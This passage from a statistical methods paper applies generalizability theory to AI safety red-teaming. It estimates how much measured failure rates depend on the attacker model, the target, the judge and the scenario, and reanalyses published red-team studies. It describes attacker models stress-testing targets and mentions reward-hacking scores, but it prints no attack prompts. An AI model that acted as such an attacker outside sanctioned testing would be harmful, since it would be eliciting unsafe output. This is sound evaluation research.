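A test with one attacker contains no information about $V(a)$. If testers correctly analysed the 500 conversations in the first column, with a separate cluster for each item, they would get 3.3 points. Their variance between items would be 0.090, because they can't separate $V(i)$ from $V(ai)$ with a single attacker. Their analysis would not include the 0.010 variance between attackers.

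Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls this "the problem of one". When a test has only one member of a facet, the analysis treats that facet as fixed, whether or not the researcher intends it. His closest parallel to a lone attacker is a single automated engine that scores every essay. The engine's owner may care only about that engine, in which case treating it as fixed is correct. But someone deciding whether to use the engine may reasonably ask how much the scores depend on the choice of engine. A company that tracks its models with an in-house attacker is in the same position as the engine's owner, but a customer reading the company's published failure rate usually has reason to ask how much that rate depends on the choice of attacker.

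Repeating a study doesn't help if each repetition has the same flaw. Brennan describes organisations that claim their essay scoring is reliable because two raters agreed closely in many separate analyses. Each analysis used only one prompt, so each overstated reliability, and averaging them didn't remove the error. Likewise, ten safety studies with one attacker each produce ten intervals that are too narrow for a claim about attackers in general. Comparing the ten failure rates gives some idea of how much results vary between attackers, but the studies probably also differ in items, judges and budgets.

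Testing with a single attacker can hide other facets too. Brennan points out that a scoring engine trained on a different set of marked essays might score differently. Similarly, a fine-tuned attacker might have been stronger or weaker if testers had used other training examples. The attacker's instructions are another hidden facet, and Slater and colleagues found that what an attacker reads beforehand can change the results considerably.

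Brennan's remedy is a separate, possibly smaller study that includes at least two members of the missing facet. Testers could run their main test with one attacker and run several attackers on a subset of the items to estimate the missing term. Calculating $V(a)$ requires at least two attackers, but estimating it well requires far more.

### Comparing two targets

Many readers want to know which of two targets is safer. If both targets face the same attacker, part of the attacker's effect cancels out. A strong attacker raises both failure rates, and only the part of its effect that differs between the targets adds error to the difference between those rates.

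To see this, add the target $t$ to the model and split each earlier component into a part that the targets share and a part specific to each target:

| Earlier component | Shared by the targets | Specific to each target |
|---|---|---|
| $V(a) = 0.010$ | 0.006 | $V(ta) = 0.004$ |
| $V(i) = 0.060$ | 0.045 | $V(ti) = 0.015$ |
| $V(ai) = 0.030$ | 0.020 | $V(tai) = 0.010$ |

When testers subtract one target's failure rate from the other's, each shared effect appears in both rates and cancels. The specific effects are independent, so their variances add up, and the same is true of the chance variation between runs:

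$$\mathrm{SE}^2_{\text{diff}} = 2\left[\frac{V(ta)}{n_a} + \frac{V(ti)}{n_i} + \frac{V(tai)}{n_a n_i} + \frac{V(e)}{n_a n_i n_r}\right].$$

The first term is the target-by-attacker interaction. As before, neither more items nor more runs can reduce it.

| Design, with 500 conversations per target | One attacker, five runs | Five attackers, one run |
|---|---|---|
| Both targets face the same attackers and items | 9.5 points | 4.9 points |
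| Same items, but different attackers for each target | 14.6 points | 7.0 points |
| Different attackers and items for each target | 14.9 points | 7.6 points |
| Binomial formula | 2.9 points | 2.9 points |

Using the same attackers and items removes about a third of the error in both columns. With one attacker, though, the standard error is still 9.5 points, so the targets would have to differ by about 19 points to reach the usual 95% threshold. With five attackers, a difference of about 10 points would be enough.

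The benefit of running more attackers depends heavily on the size of the interaction. With one attacker, the standard error would be 3.1 points if the attackers' effects were entirely shared and 14.5 points if none of their effect were shared. In the first case, there would be little reason to run more attackers. Readers can't tell from a single-attacker comparison which case applies.

In a ranking of many targets, the interaction also limits how reliable the ranking can be. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, derives this limit for benchmarks in which a language model scores the answers. His measure of reliability is the generalizability coefficient, the share of the variance in measured scores that reflects real differences between the systems. With attackers in place of judges, one attacker and unlimited items, the coefficient can't exceed

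$$\frac{V(t)}{V(t)+V(ta)},$$

where $V(t)$ is the variance of the targets' true failure rates. If those rates have a standard deviation of 10 points and $V(ta)$ is 0.004, the limit is 0.71 with one attacker. It rises to 0.93 with five, because the interaction term is then divided by five.

### Estimating the components by analysis of variance

In practice, testers don't know the components and have to estimate them from the results, traditionally by analysis of variance. For one target and a complete crossed design, they calculate the mean squares in this table. The example column shows the values they would get, on average, with five attackers, 100 items and one run per pair.

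| Mean square | Calculation | Expected value | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| $MS(a)$ | Variance of the attackers' measured rates, times $n_i n_r$ | $V(e) + n_r V(ai) + n_i n_r V(a)$ | 1.14 |
| $MS(i)$ | Variance of the items' measured rates, times $n_a n_r$ | $V(e) + n_r V(ai) + n_a n_r V(i)$ | 0.44 |
| $MS(ai)$ | Variance between pairs after subtracting the attacker and item averages, times $n_r$ | $V(e) + n_r V(ai)$ | 0.14 |
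| $MS(e)$ | Variance between runs of the same pair | $V(e)$ | Needs two runs |

The attackers' measured rates vary for two reasons: the attackers really differ, and each rate includes some noise. $MS(ai)$ measures the noise, so subtracting it leaves the real differences:

$$\hat V(a) = \frac{MS(a) - MS(ai)}{n_i n_r} = \frac{1.14 - 0.14}{100} = 0.010.$$

The same subtraction for items gives $(0.44 - 0.14)/5 = 0.060$. With one run per pair, testers can't divide the remaining 0.14 between $V(ai)$ and $V(e)$, but they don't need to if they only want the standard error of the test they ran. Both components have the same divisor in that case, and the whole formula simplifies to

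$$\widehat{\mathrm{SE}}^2 = \frac{MS(a) + MS(i) - MS(ai)}{n_a n_i n_r} = \frac{1.14 + 0.44 - 0.14}{500} = 0.00288.$$

This is the same 5.4 points as before. Testers need to separate the two components only if they want to predict the effect of changing the number of runs, and this requires at least two runs per pair.

To compare two targets, testers can subtract one target's result from the other's for each attacker-item pair, then apply the same formula to the differences. Subtracting cancels the shared effects, so no further adjustment is necessary.

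The estimate of $V(a)$ is sometimes negative, because the attackers' rates differ less than expected from noise alone. The usual practice is to replace a negative estimate with zero. With few attackers, a negative estimate can easily occur by chance even if the attackers differ a good deal, so an estimate of zero isn't evidence that the choice of attacker doesn't matter.

The calculation also assumes that each repeated run produces new responses. In Anand's study, the service that passed requests to the judges initially returned saved answers for 99.8% of the repeated requests. The variance between runs appeared to be zero until he found the fault through the response identifiers. If a safety test sends its attacker's requests through a similar service, the same fault could make the attacker appear perfectly consistent.

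### Mixed logistic models

Analysis of variance works best when every attacker has the same number of runs on every item. Real tests lose runs to server errors and refusals. Smith and Kline (2025), in *Unbalanced and Missing Data Generalizability Analyses*, adapt the method to incomplete data, but a more common solution is a mixed model. Such a model combines fixed effects, here one for each target, with random effects for attackers and items. For results that are either failures or passes, testers can use the logistic version:

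$$\mathrm{logit}\,P(Y_{tair} = 1) = \mu_t + u_a + v_i + w_{ai} + x_{ta} + y_{ti}.$$

The attacker effects $u_a$ come from a normal distribution whose variance the software estimates, and each of the other random effects has its own variance. The terms $x_{ta}$ and $y_{ti}$ are the target's interactions with attackers and items. The data file has one row per run. Judd and colleagues recommend including every variance the design lets testers estimate, and dropping the complicated interactions first if the software can't fit the model.

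The logistic model also separates attacker strength from interaction differently. A stronger attacker can shrink the gap between two targets in percentage points without changing it on the logit scale, as in the earlier example with failure rates of 45% and 55%. The shrinkage counts as target-by-attacker interaction in an analysis of variance, but entirely as greater attacker strength in the logistic model. Both descriptions are valid, but an interaction estimated on one scale can't be used in a formula for the other.

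The results of a logistic model are harder to interpret. With components like those in the example, and assuming normal effects on the logit scale, the target model fails only about 17% of the time against a typical attacker on a typical item, but 30% of the time on average over all attackers and items. The mean is higher because a minority of attacker-item pairs nearly always cause a failure. Testers who convert $\mu_t$ directly to a percentage will report 17% as the failure rate. To get the mean, they need to average the predicted probability over many simulated attackers and items.

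When runs are missing, a mixed model's estimates are right only if the runs went missing at random after accounting for the attacker, target and item. Judd and colleagues call the assumption of random loss highly dubious. If an attacker mostly refuses when it is about to write its most dangerous messages, the remaining runs will give a misleading failure rate even with a mixed model. Judd and colleagues also warn about published studies that misspecify the design of their mixed models, treating stimuli that all participants saw as if each participant had seen different ones. This amounts to ignoring the variation between stimuli and can produce too many false positives.

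### When attackers face different items

Some tests give each attacker its own items, for example because each testing team wrote its own list. Items are then nested within attackers. Nobody can tell whether an item had a high failure rate because it was easy or because it suited that attacker, so $V(i)$ and $V(ai)$ merge into one component, and the error variance becomes

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{V(a)}{n_a} + \frac{V(i) + V(ai)}{n_a n_i} + \frac{V(e)}{n_a n_i n_r},$$

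where $n_i$ is now the number of items per attacker. The attacker term is the same as in the crossed design.

| Five attackers and 500 conversations | Different items in total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All attackers face the same 100 items, one run each | 100 | 5.4 points |
| Each attacker has its own 100 items, one run each | 500 | 4.9 points |
| Each attacker has its own 20 items, five runs each | 100 | 5.6 points |

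If good items are plentiful, nesting is slightly more precise because the test covers more of them. Judd and colleagues make the same point about participants who each see different stimuli. If items are limited, nesting is no more precise. Nesting also makes the attackers harder to compare, because one attacker's list may be easier than another's. The choice matters little here because differences between attackers account for most of the error in all three designs.

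A crossed pilot lets testers predict the error of more designs than a nested one does. Brennan shows that testers can add the components from a crossed study to predict the error of a nested design, but they can't split a nested study's merged component to predict the error of a crossed one.

Nesting attackers within targets is a more serious problem. This happens when each company tests its own model with its own attacker, or when a separate attacker trains against each target. In the illustrative comparison, nesting raised the standard error from 4.9 to 7.0 points with five attackers, and from 9.5 to 14.6 with one. If the companies also deliberately choose attackers of different strengths, the difference between their failure rates is biased too.

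### Attackers are not a random sample

Testers choose attacker models that they can afford, that have an accessible API and that will write attacks, rather than drawing them at random. Data Colada, a blog on research methods in behavioural science, similarly complains that papers on stimulus selection implicitly assume that any sample of stimuli is random or representative.

The complaint is fair, but treating the attackers as fixed doesn't answer it. Testers who make claims about attackers they didn't use are generalising from a sample, however they chose it. If they treat the attackers as fixed, they make the stronger assumption that $V(a)$ is zero. The random-facet calculation gives the error the claim would have if the tested attackers were a fair sample of those it covers. This error is usually a lower bound on the real uncertainty, because it omits bias from unrepresentative selection.

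The calculation is meaningful only if testers say which attackers the claim covers. Brennan leaves this choice to the investigator. One investigator might accept college instructors with a doctorate in English as raters, another might want high-school teachers, and each can ignore results that concern only the other's raters. Testers might define their attackers as "open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters, with their refusals removed, limited to ten turns". A reader who worries about stronger attackers then knows that the result doesn't apply to them.

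The definition can greatly change the answer. For one set of questions, Anand calculated that a single judge's reliability could not exceed 0.60, however many items were used, if the judge came from a set of nine that included a deliberately weak model and an outdated one. With only the six current models, the limit was 0.80. Adding a few weak attackers to a safety test would inflate $V(a)$ in the same way.

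Sometimes testers can list every attacker that the claim covers. If the list has $N_a$ attackers and they try a random $n_a$ of them, the first term of the error formula becomes

$$V(a)\left(\frac{1}{n_a} - \frac{1}{N_a}\right).$$

With five attackers from a list of ten, the standard error in the example falls from 5.4 to 4.3 points. If the testers try all ten, the attacker variance term disappears and the attackers are a fixed facet.

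### Related attackers carry less information

The formula also assumes that the attackers' effects are independent. Models from the same company share training data and methods, and models from different companies have learned from much of the same internet text. In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026), 16 language models rated transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons. The models' ratings were closer to one another than to human experts' ratings, and the choice of model and prompting strategy accounted for only 15% of the error. Anand found that judges from different model families disagreed roughly twice as much as judges from the same family. Both studies examined judging, so they show only that related models can share errors, and attackers may behave differently.

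The effect on the standard error can be large. Suppose that 0.006 of the 0.010 in $V(a)$ comes from differences between model families and 0.004 from differences within them. With $n_f$ families and equal numbers of attackers from each, the attacker term becomes

$$\frac{V(f)}{n_f} + \frac{V(a{:}f)}{n_a},$$

where $V(f)$ is the variance between families and $V(a{:}f)$ is the variance within them. Five attackers from five families give the same 5.4 points as before. Five attackers from one family give 8.8 points.

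Testers with five attackers from one family wouldn't notice the problem, because the attackers would differ only by the within-family component. The analysis of variance would estimate $V(a)$ at about 0.004 and give a standard error of 4.1 points, so the result would look more precise even though it is less precise. Taking attackers from several families reduces this error, but it can't remove the bias from a weakness that all current models share, which is like the shared error of user simulators.

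### Three attackers barely identify the variance

A further objection is that most tests include too few attackers to estimate $V(a)$. If the attackers' true rates are normally distributed and each attacker has enough runs to make the noise negligible, then $(n_a - 1)$ times the ratio of the estimated to the true variance follows a chi-squared distribution with $n_a - 1$ degrees of freedom. This gives a 95% interval for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate:

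| Attackers | 95% interval for the standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 times the estimate |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 times |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 times |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 times |

If three attackers have an estimated standard deviation of 10 points, the interval runs from about 5 to 63 points. The upper end is impossible, because failure rates with a mean of 30% can't have a standard deviation above 46 points. Testing three attackers can show that the choice of attacker matters, but it gives little information about how much.

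When the variance between attackers is poorly estimated, the interval for the failure rate should be wider to allow for that uncertainty. The binomial formula instead assumes that the variance is zero. Judd and colleagues use Satterthwaite's approximation, which calculates the effective degrees of freedom when an error combines several mean squares. For the example with five attackers, it gives 6.3 degrees of freedom and a multiplier of about 2.4 in place of the usual 1.96. The 95% interval for the failure rate is then 17% to 43%, compared with 26% to 34% under the binomial formula.

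Mixed-model software doesn't always make this adjustment. Standard maximum-likelihood estimates of the variance also tend to be too low when there are few attackers. In the simplest case, maximum likelihood divides by $n_a$ instead of $n_a - 1$, which would give an unbiased estimate, so with three attackers it underestimates the variance by a third on average.

Testing more targets makes the target-by-attacker interaction easier to estimate. With two targets and five attackers, the interaction has only four degrees of freedom, the same as $V(a)$ for one target. With ten targets and the same five attackers it has 36, and the interval for its standard deviation narrows to between 0.8 and 1.3 times the estimate. This assumes that the interaction is about equally large for all the targets, which may be wrong if the list mixes heavily defended models with ones that almost always fail. The extra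 targets add no information about the shared part of $V(a)$, since there are still only five attackers.

### When a fixed facet or a prior is better

Treating the attackers as fixed is better when the claim is about those specific attackers. For example, a company may check each new version of its model against the same four attackers, or a contract or regulation may name the attackers to use.

A fixed analysis can also be more honest when testers have two or three very different attackers, such as a small open-weight model and a specially trained one. The average of such a pair doesn't describe any population readers are likely to care about, and a variance estimated from two attackers has only one degree of freedom, which makes it close to useless. Testers can instead report each attacker's failure rate with its own standard error and limit their conclusions to those attackers. However,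 readers will often generalise anyway, and the narrow intervals may encourage them to.

Testers who have few attackers but want to make a general claim can use a Bayesian model with a prior for the standard deviation between attackers. The prior is a probability distribution over the values they consider plausible before the test. Suppose they choose a half-normal prior with a scale of 15 points, which puts a 95% chance on values below about 29 points. Three attackers then have failure rates of 20%, 30% and 40%, each measured with negligible noise, so their standard deviation is 10 points. The 95% interval for the standard deviation between attackers runs from about 5.5 to 29 points, compared with 5 to 63 without the prior.

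The lower end hardly moves, because rates that are 20 points apart are strong evidence that the attackers differ. The upper end comes almost entirely from the prior, and it rises to about 47 if the testers double the prior's scale to 30 points. Measured variance components from earlier tests are a better basis for the prior than a guess, if the attackers and targets are similar. Testers should report the prior and repeat the analysis with at least one wider alternative. If the conclusion changes, three attackers were too few to support it.

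## What measured decompositions of attacker, target and judge show

The examples in the previous section used invented variance components, and few measured ones are available. Gautam and colleagues split the variance of SimpleAudit's scores among target, attacker and judge, then did the same for Petri. *Adaptive Adversaries* doesn't include this analysis, but the split can be calculated from its published counts.

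### SimpleAudit's decomposition

Gautam and colleagues tested safety-trained and altered versions of the Qwen3.5 targets described earlier, which have 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters. The attackers and judges were models of the same three sizes plus a 122B model, and each had to be at least as capable as the target. This allowed 16 combinations of attacker and judge for the 4B targets, nine for the 9B targets and four for the 35B targets. They ran each combination ten times on each version of the target, which produced 580 scores. Each score is an average over the same eight Norwegian safety and legal scenarios.

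Different judges scored the same transcripts, so the 580 scores come from only 180 sets of conversations. The researchers kept the eight scenarios fixed because estimating the variance between sets of scenarios would have taken far more computing than they had available.

They fitted a model in which each score is the sum of a target effect, an attacker effect, a judge effect and a residual. For each factor $f$, they report partial eta-squared:

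$$\eta^2_f = \frac{SS_f}{SS_f + SS_{\text{res}}}.$$

$SS_{\text{res}}$ is the sum of squared errors after fitting all three factors. $SS_f$ is how much larger that sum would be without factor $f$. The table gives the results with 95% intervals. The last column adds GPT-5 as an attacker and a judge.

| Factor | All targets | Safe targets only | Altered targets only | All targets, GPT-5 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
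| Target | 0.52 (0.41–0.62) | 0.86 (0.81–0.90) | 0.77 (0.69–0.85) | 0.46 |
| Attacker | 0.28 (0.21–0.39) | 0.73 (0.65–0.81) | 0.39 (0.26–0.54) | 0.39 |
| Judge | 0.25 (0.18–0.34) | 0.69 (0.57–0.78) | 0.40 (0.28–0.55) | 0.18 |

The target has the highest value in every column, which is what Gautam and colleagues wanted to show. The attacker and the judge still matter a good deal, and the researchers say that anyone who replaces either one must revalidate the tool.

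### Why these are not shares of the variance

The three partial eta-squared values for safe targets add up to 2.28, so they can't be shares of a total. Each one compares a factor with the residual and leaves out the other two factors. The attacker's value, 0.734 before rounding, means that its sum of squares is $0.734/0.266 \approx 2.8$ times the residual. The same conversion gives 6.1 for the target and 2.2 for the judge. Dividing each by the sum of all four parts, including 1 for the residual, gives shares of roughly 50% for the target, 23% for the attacker, 18% for the judge and 8% for the residual. Reading 0.73 as a share would therefore overstate the attacker's part about threefold. These shares are approximate because the design is unbalanced.

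The values also depend on which models the researchers included. Adding GPT-5 to an otherwise unchanged set of models raised the attacker's value from 0.28 to 0.39 and lowered the judge's from 0.25 to 0.18. GPT-5 was an extreme attacker that pushed scores down, but as a judge it agreed fairly well with the larger Qwen models.

The small judges agreed with GPT-5 much less. Of the cases that GPT-5 rated critical or high, the 4B judge rated 44% "low" or "pass", the 35B and 122B judges about 10%, and GPT-5 itself 4% when it judged the transcripts again. Much of the judge's 0.25 may therefore come from judges that Gautam and colleagues consider unsuitable for real use. The attacker's 0.28 is also limited, since it was measured on four sizes of one model family and is weak evidence about attackers from different companies.

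### Do judge effects cancel between targets?

Gautam and colleagues advise users to compare targets instead of relying on absolute scores. They argue that judge effects largely cancel in such comparisons while attacker effects do not, which would make the attacker the more important choice. To see what this claim requires, take two targets that face the same attacker $a$ and the same judge $j$. Leaving out higher-order interactions and chance, the difference between their scores is

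$$Y_{1aj} - Y_{2aj} = (t_1 - t_2) + \big[(ta)_{1a} - (ta)_{2a}\big] + \big[(tj)_{1j} - (tj)_{2j}\big],$$

where $t$ is a target's own effect, $(ta)$ is the target-by-attacker interaction and $(tj)$ is the target-by-judge interaction. Shared effects cancel, as in the previous section, which leaves only the interactions, and the fitted model contains neither of them. Under that model, attacker effects and judge effects would both cancel completely, so the values of 0.28 and 0.25 can't support a difference between the two.

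The claim about attackers has other support, because the safe targets differed less when GPT-5 was the attacker. The claim about judges is weaker. Gautam and colleagues note that the larger judges mostly disagreed by at most one severity step and rarely disagreed about whether a failure was critical. But small disagreements can favour one target. If a judge misses 10% of severe failures, two targets with true rates of 50% and 10% appear to have rates of 45% and 9%, which shrinks the gap from 40 points to 36. With the 4B judge's miss rate of 44%, the gap shrinks to 22 points.

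Gautam and colleagues' results on telling safe targets from altered ones show no clear asymmetry between judge and attacker either. Replacing the 35B judge with the 122B judge changed the AUROC by an average of 0.035 in absolute terms, and making the same switch for the attacker changed it by 0.040. Many of the AUROC values are close to the maximum of 1, so the comparison is crude. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much of the judge variance would cancel, and they don't claim that all of it would.

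In *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026), two judges scored the same 800 conversations, in which a simulated user either grew attached to one of eight targets (the escalating condition) or did not (the control condition). Both judges ranked the targets in the same order. But on 10 of 24 planned comparisons between escalating and control conversations with the same target, the judges' scores led to opposite conclusions, and in seven of these the effects had opposite signs. Subtracting one condition from the other therefore did not cancel the judge's effect.

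In *Adaptive Adversaries*, changing the judge also changed the order of the targets. The judge there is a set of fixed rules, and the researchers also tried broader rules that search the whole output for prohibited content. Under the broader rules, failures out of 315 battles per target rose from 25 to 48 for Opus, from 30 to 34 for GPT-5.4 and from 53 to 70 for Gemini. The change added 7.3 points to Opus's failure rate but only 1.3 to GPT-5.4's, which moved Opus from 1.6 points below GPT-5.4 to 4.4 points above it. The broader rules aren't necessarily better, because some of the extra detections were cases where the target only repeated text that the attacker had supplied.

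The effects of the attacker and the judge can also interact. *BLOOM-WILT* (2026) tested one target, using Gemma 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each as both scenario writer and judge. Switching the judge from Gemma to Sonnet lowered the measured rate by 3.5 points when Gemma had written the scenarios and by 8.1 points when Sonnet had. With only one target, the experiment can't show what would cancel in a comparison between targets, but a statistical model with only main effects would miss the difference between these two drops.

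### The same analysis for Petri

Gautam and colleagues ran Petri on the same scenarios and targets, with the 35B and 122B models as attackers and judges. Petri scores each transcript on 38 dimensions, and the results differ between them:

| Petri dimension | Target | Attacker | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Concerning", all targets | 0.20 | at most 0.16 | at most 0.16 |
| "Concerning", safe targets only | 0.81 | at most 0.16 | at most 0.16 |
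| "Admirable", all targets | 0.20 (0.13–0.29) | near 0 | 0.26 (0.18–0.33) |
| "Unprompted bizarre behavior", all targets | about 0.5 | under 0.03 | under 0.03 |

On "admirable", the judge matters at least as much as the target, so a ranking on this dimension could reflect the judge as much as the models. On "concerning", the attacker's value is small, but the experiment had only two attackers, both from the upper end of SimpleAudit's range, and a larger difference between attackers could give a different result. When Slater and colleagues used Petri with attackers from two companies and no extra material, reward-hacking scores for the same two targets were near the minimum with one attacker and well above it with the other.

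Even if a dimension's scores depend mainly on the target, the dimension may not measure safety. Scores for bizarre behavior depended mainly on the target, but they seem to reflect its size, since at the 9B and 35B sizes they separated safe models from altered ones no better than chance.

The pooled figures for both tools have another problem. On "concerning", the safe and altered 9B models differ by more than 3.5 points on a ten-point scale, while single runs typically differ from their average by only about half a point. Pooling safe and altered models should therefore raise the target's value, but the pooled value is 0.20, compared with 0.81 for safe targets alone and 0.51 for altered ones.

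SimpleAudit's value drops in the same way. According to Gautam and colleagues, the pooled fit treats the six models as six separate targets. If so, the target's sum of squares should be at least the total from the two separate fits, because pooling adds the gap between safe and altered models. But when calculated from the published values, it is only 42% to 61% of that total. A likely explanation is that the analysis grouped the targets by size and left that gap in the residual. In that case, the pooled values are too low for all three factors, and the separate fits are a better guide. The target still ranks first in both of SimpleAudit's separate fits.

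### Attackers in the 945-run matrix

The main experiment in *Adaptive Adversaries* crosses three attackers with three targets, so it can show the target-by-attacker interaction that Gautam and colleagues left out. Across the three targets, Opus succeeded in 53 of 315 battles, Gemini in 38 and GPT-5.4 in 17.

If attackers and targets did not interact, each pair's success rate would equal the attacker's average rate plus the target's average rate minus the overall rate of 11.4%. The last three columns give the difference between the observed rate and this prediction, in percentage points.

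| Attacker | Average success rate | Target: Opus 4.6 | Target: GPT-5.4 | Target: Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.8% | +1.0 | +0.3 | −1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.4% | +1.0 | +3.2 | −4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.1% | −1.9 | −3.5 | +5.4 |

With 105 runs per pair, each of these differences has a standard error of about 2 points. Gemini's success rate against itself stands out most, at 22.9% compared with the 17.5% predicted from the averages. All three models did better than predicted against themselves, with an average success rate of 14.6% compared with 9.8% for the other six pairs. This may be a real advantage, since a model might anticipate its own responses, but the pattern was noticed after the fact and rests on only nine pairs.

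The binomial formula, which treats all runs as independent, gives the nine rates standard errors of 1.6 to 4.1 points. A claim about other scenarios requires clustering the runs by scenario, which raises the standard error for Gemini against itself from 4.1 to 8.2 points. Clustering also raises the standard error of the 11.4-point gap between the Opus and GPT-5.4 attackers from 2.5 to 4.8 points.

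The paper also lists the number of successes for each attacker, target and scenario. An analysis of variance on these counts, with all three facets treated as random, gives the following estimates.

| Source | Variance component | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.0010 | 1% |
| Attacker | 0.0018 | 2% |
| Target-by-attacker interaction | 0.0009 | 1% |
| Scenario | 0.0146 | 14% |
| Attacker-by-scenario interaction | 0.0175 | 17% |
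| Target-by-scenario interaction | 0.0135 | 13% |
| Three-way interaction | 0.0113 | 11% |
| Repeated runs | 0.0429 | 41% |

These are shares of the variance of a single result, so they do add up to 100%. The attacker's overall strength accounts for only 2%, but the attacker also affects the result because different attackers do well in different scenarios. Opus won 7 of 15 battles in which the target extracted action items from a meeting transcript, and Gemini won none. When the target drafted replies to support tickets, Gemini won all 15 and Opus won 9. SimpleAudit's decomposition can't show such effects because every score averages over the same eight scenarios.

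The small variance components still matter because adding scenarios or runs doesn't shrink them. The attacker component of 0.0018 corresponds to a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points in attackers' average success rates, and the target-by-attacker component to 3.1 points. When the formula for comparing two targets includes all the components, the standard error of a difference between failure rates in this experiment is about 5 points. The 8.9-point gap between Gemini and Opus as targets is then 1.8 standard errors, compared with 3.4 under the binomial formula.

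With only three attackers and three targets, the estimates are rough. The target-by-attacker interaction is clearly more than chance within these 21 scenarios ($p \approx 0.001$), but the evidence that it holds for scenarios in general is weak ($p \approx 0.10$). The evidence that GPT-5.4 is a weaker attacker is stronger. In a replication with 20 battles per pair on each of three scenarios, it won 6 of 180, while Opus won 33 and Gemini won 32. However, the researchers chose those scenarios after seeing the first results, so the size of the gap may not be typical.

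Items also differed widely in another experiment. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) fitted a logistic model to attacks on models protected by various defences, and found that the choice of harmful behaviour accounted for 69% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded. That figure is on the logit scale, so it isn't directly comparable with the 14% for scenarios in the table.

### A single-turn test with no attacker

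The most detailed decomposition of a safety benchmark's error concerns single questions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, analysed 141 answers by four models to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Three language models judged each answer. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, differences between items for 20.8%, the interaction between item and judge for 16.7%, and the interaction between judge and instruction wording for 12.4%.

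Messing's percentages describe the variance of the benchmark's average score, not of a single verdict, so the 43.8% for judges does not mean that judges differ more than items do. Averaging divides the variance between items by 141 and the variance between judges by only three. If the percentages refer to the full set of items and judges, the variance component for items is about 22 times the one for judges. Judges dominate the error of the average because there are so few of them, just as the attacker dominates in a test with hundreds of items and one attacker.

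AILuminate's prompts are written in advance, so the analysis has no attacker facet. Adding one would reduce the judges' share even if the judges disagreed as much as before. The 43.8% therefore can't be compared with SimpleAudit's 0.25 to argue that judges matter more in one kind of test than the other. It also doesn't show whether judge effects cancel between targets, because Messing counts each model's answer as a separate item and, as he acknowledges, his analysis doesn't capture the interaction between the judge and the model tested.

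### Studies with the attacker as a random effect

No published safety test seems to have estimated the attacker as a random effect. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) comes close. Its statistical model includes random effects for the target (variance 0.074 on the logit scale) and the type of risk (0.046). But the study changed the attacker only in a replication, which replaced an open-weight model with a frontier one. Success rates rose overall and the main findings held, which supports those findings but doesn't provide an estimate of the variance between attackers.

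Tests with simulated users have the same gap. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) examined how chatbots respond to users with delusions, and its statistical models include random effects for the persona and the conversation but not for the model that plays the user. Singh and colleagues used four personas, all played by Claude Sonnet 4. In both studies, any habits of the simulator are part of every result. Slater and colleagues varied the attacker, but they treated each attacker-target pair as a single fixed factor because either model can change the direction of a conversation. This allows for interactions between attacker and target but does not separate the attacker's overall effect from its effect on a particular target.

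*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) is an example of a complete analysis from outside safety testing. The study fully crossed five facets: the person being rated, the rating model and three features of how the model received its task. This let the researchers calculate mean squares for all 31 main effects and interactions. Their error term for comparing people includes every interaction that involves the person. These interactions correspond to the target-by-attacker and target-by-judge terms missing from SimpleAudit's model.

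## Choosing the number of attackers, items and runs, and reporting the result

Testers who want a failure rate that holds for attackers in general can plan the test in five steps:

1. State which attackers the result should cover.
2. Run a small pilot in which several of those attackers all face the same items.
3. Estimate the variance components from the pilot.
4. Predict the standard error and cost of several possible designs, and choose one.
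5. Run the main test.

In generalizability theory, the pilot and its estimates make up the generalizability study, and the comparison of designs is the decision study. The decision study needs no new conversations, because testers only put different numbers of attackers, items and runs into the error formula.

Messing compared 360 designs for the single-turn benchmark AILuminate by their predicted standard error and cost. His baseline was 141 items, each scored once by one judge with one wording of the instructions. Using three judges and three wordings cut the standard error by 49% and cost nine times as much. Moving to five wordings and eight repetitions cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the baseline cost. Tests with an attacker can use the same method but need their own figures.

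### The pilot

A pilot needs enough attackers to usefully estimate the variance between them. Suppose testers can run 200 pilot conversations and estimate the standard deviation between attackers at 10 points. With five attackers, 20 items and two runs per pair, the 95% interval for that standard deviation runs from about 3 to 34 points. With ten attackers, 20 items and one run per pair, it runs from about 3 to 22. The second pilot can't separate $V(ai)$ from $V(e)$ unless the testers repeat some of the pairs.

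Even the second pilot leaves the size of the main test very uncertain. Reaching a standard error of 5 points would require one attacker if the standard deviation were 3 points and 20 attackers if it were 22 points, even with unlimited items. Testers can plan for a value above their estimate, or combine the pilot with components from earlier tests. They can also add attackers in stages until the interval is narrow enough. They should decide when to stop based on the width of the interval and not on the failure rate, because stopping when the rate looks good would bias the estimated rate.

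One faulty attacker can distort the estimates. In Messing's analysis of a multiple-choice exam, one of five prompt wordings left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off. Differences between wordings accounted for 2.7% of the error variance without that wording, but would have accounted for 70% if he had kept it and scored the cut-off responses as wrong. An attacker that refuses or drifts could inflate $V(a)$ in the same way, so testers should read some pilot conversations before estimating anything.

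Fixed rules for the number of runs are unreliable. In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin (2026) studied the effect of repeatedly asking language models which brands they recommend. He is affiliated with a company that sells a product based on the method. The first version of the paper proposed fixed tiers, but he withdrew them after finding that the figures behind them came from a synthetic data generator. In the corrected results, five runs gave a reliability of 0.96 across 250 different questions but only 0.27 across five versions of one question. He now recommends using a pilot to set the number of runs.

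### Comparing designs

The illustrative components from earlier show how a decision study works. For a standard error of 5 points, the variance must be at most $0.05^2 = 0.0025$:

$$\frac{0.010}{n_a} + \frac{0.060}{n_i} + \frac{0.030}{n_a n_i} + \frac{0.110}{n_a n_i n_r} \le 0.0025.$$

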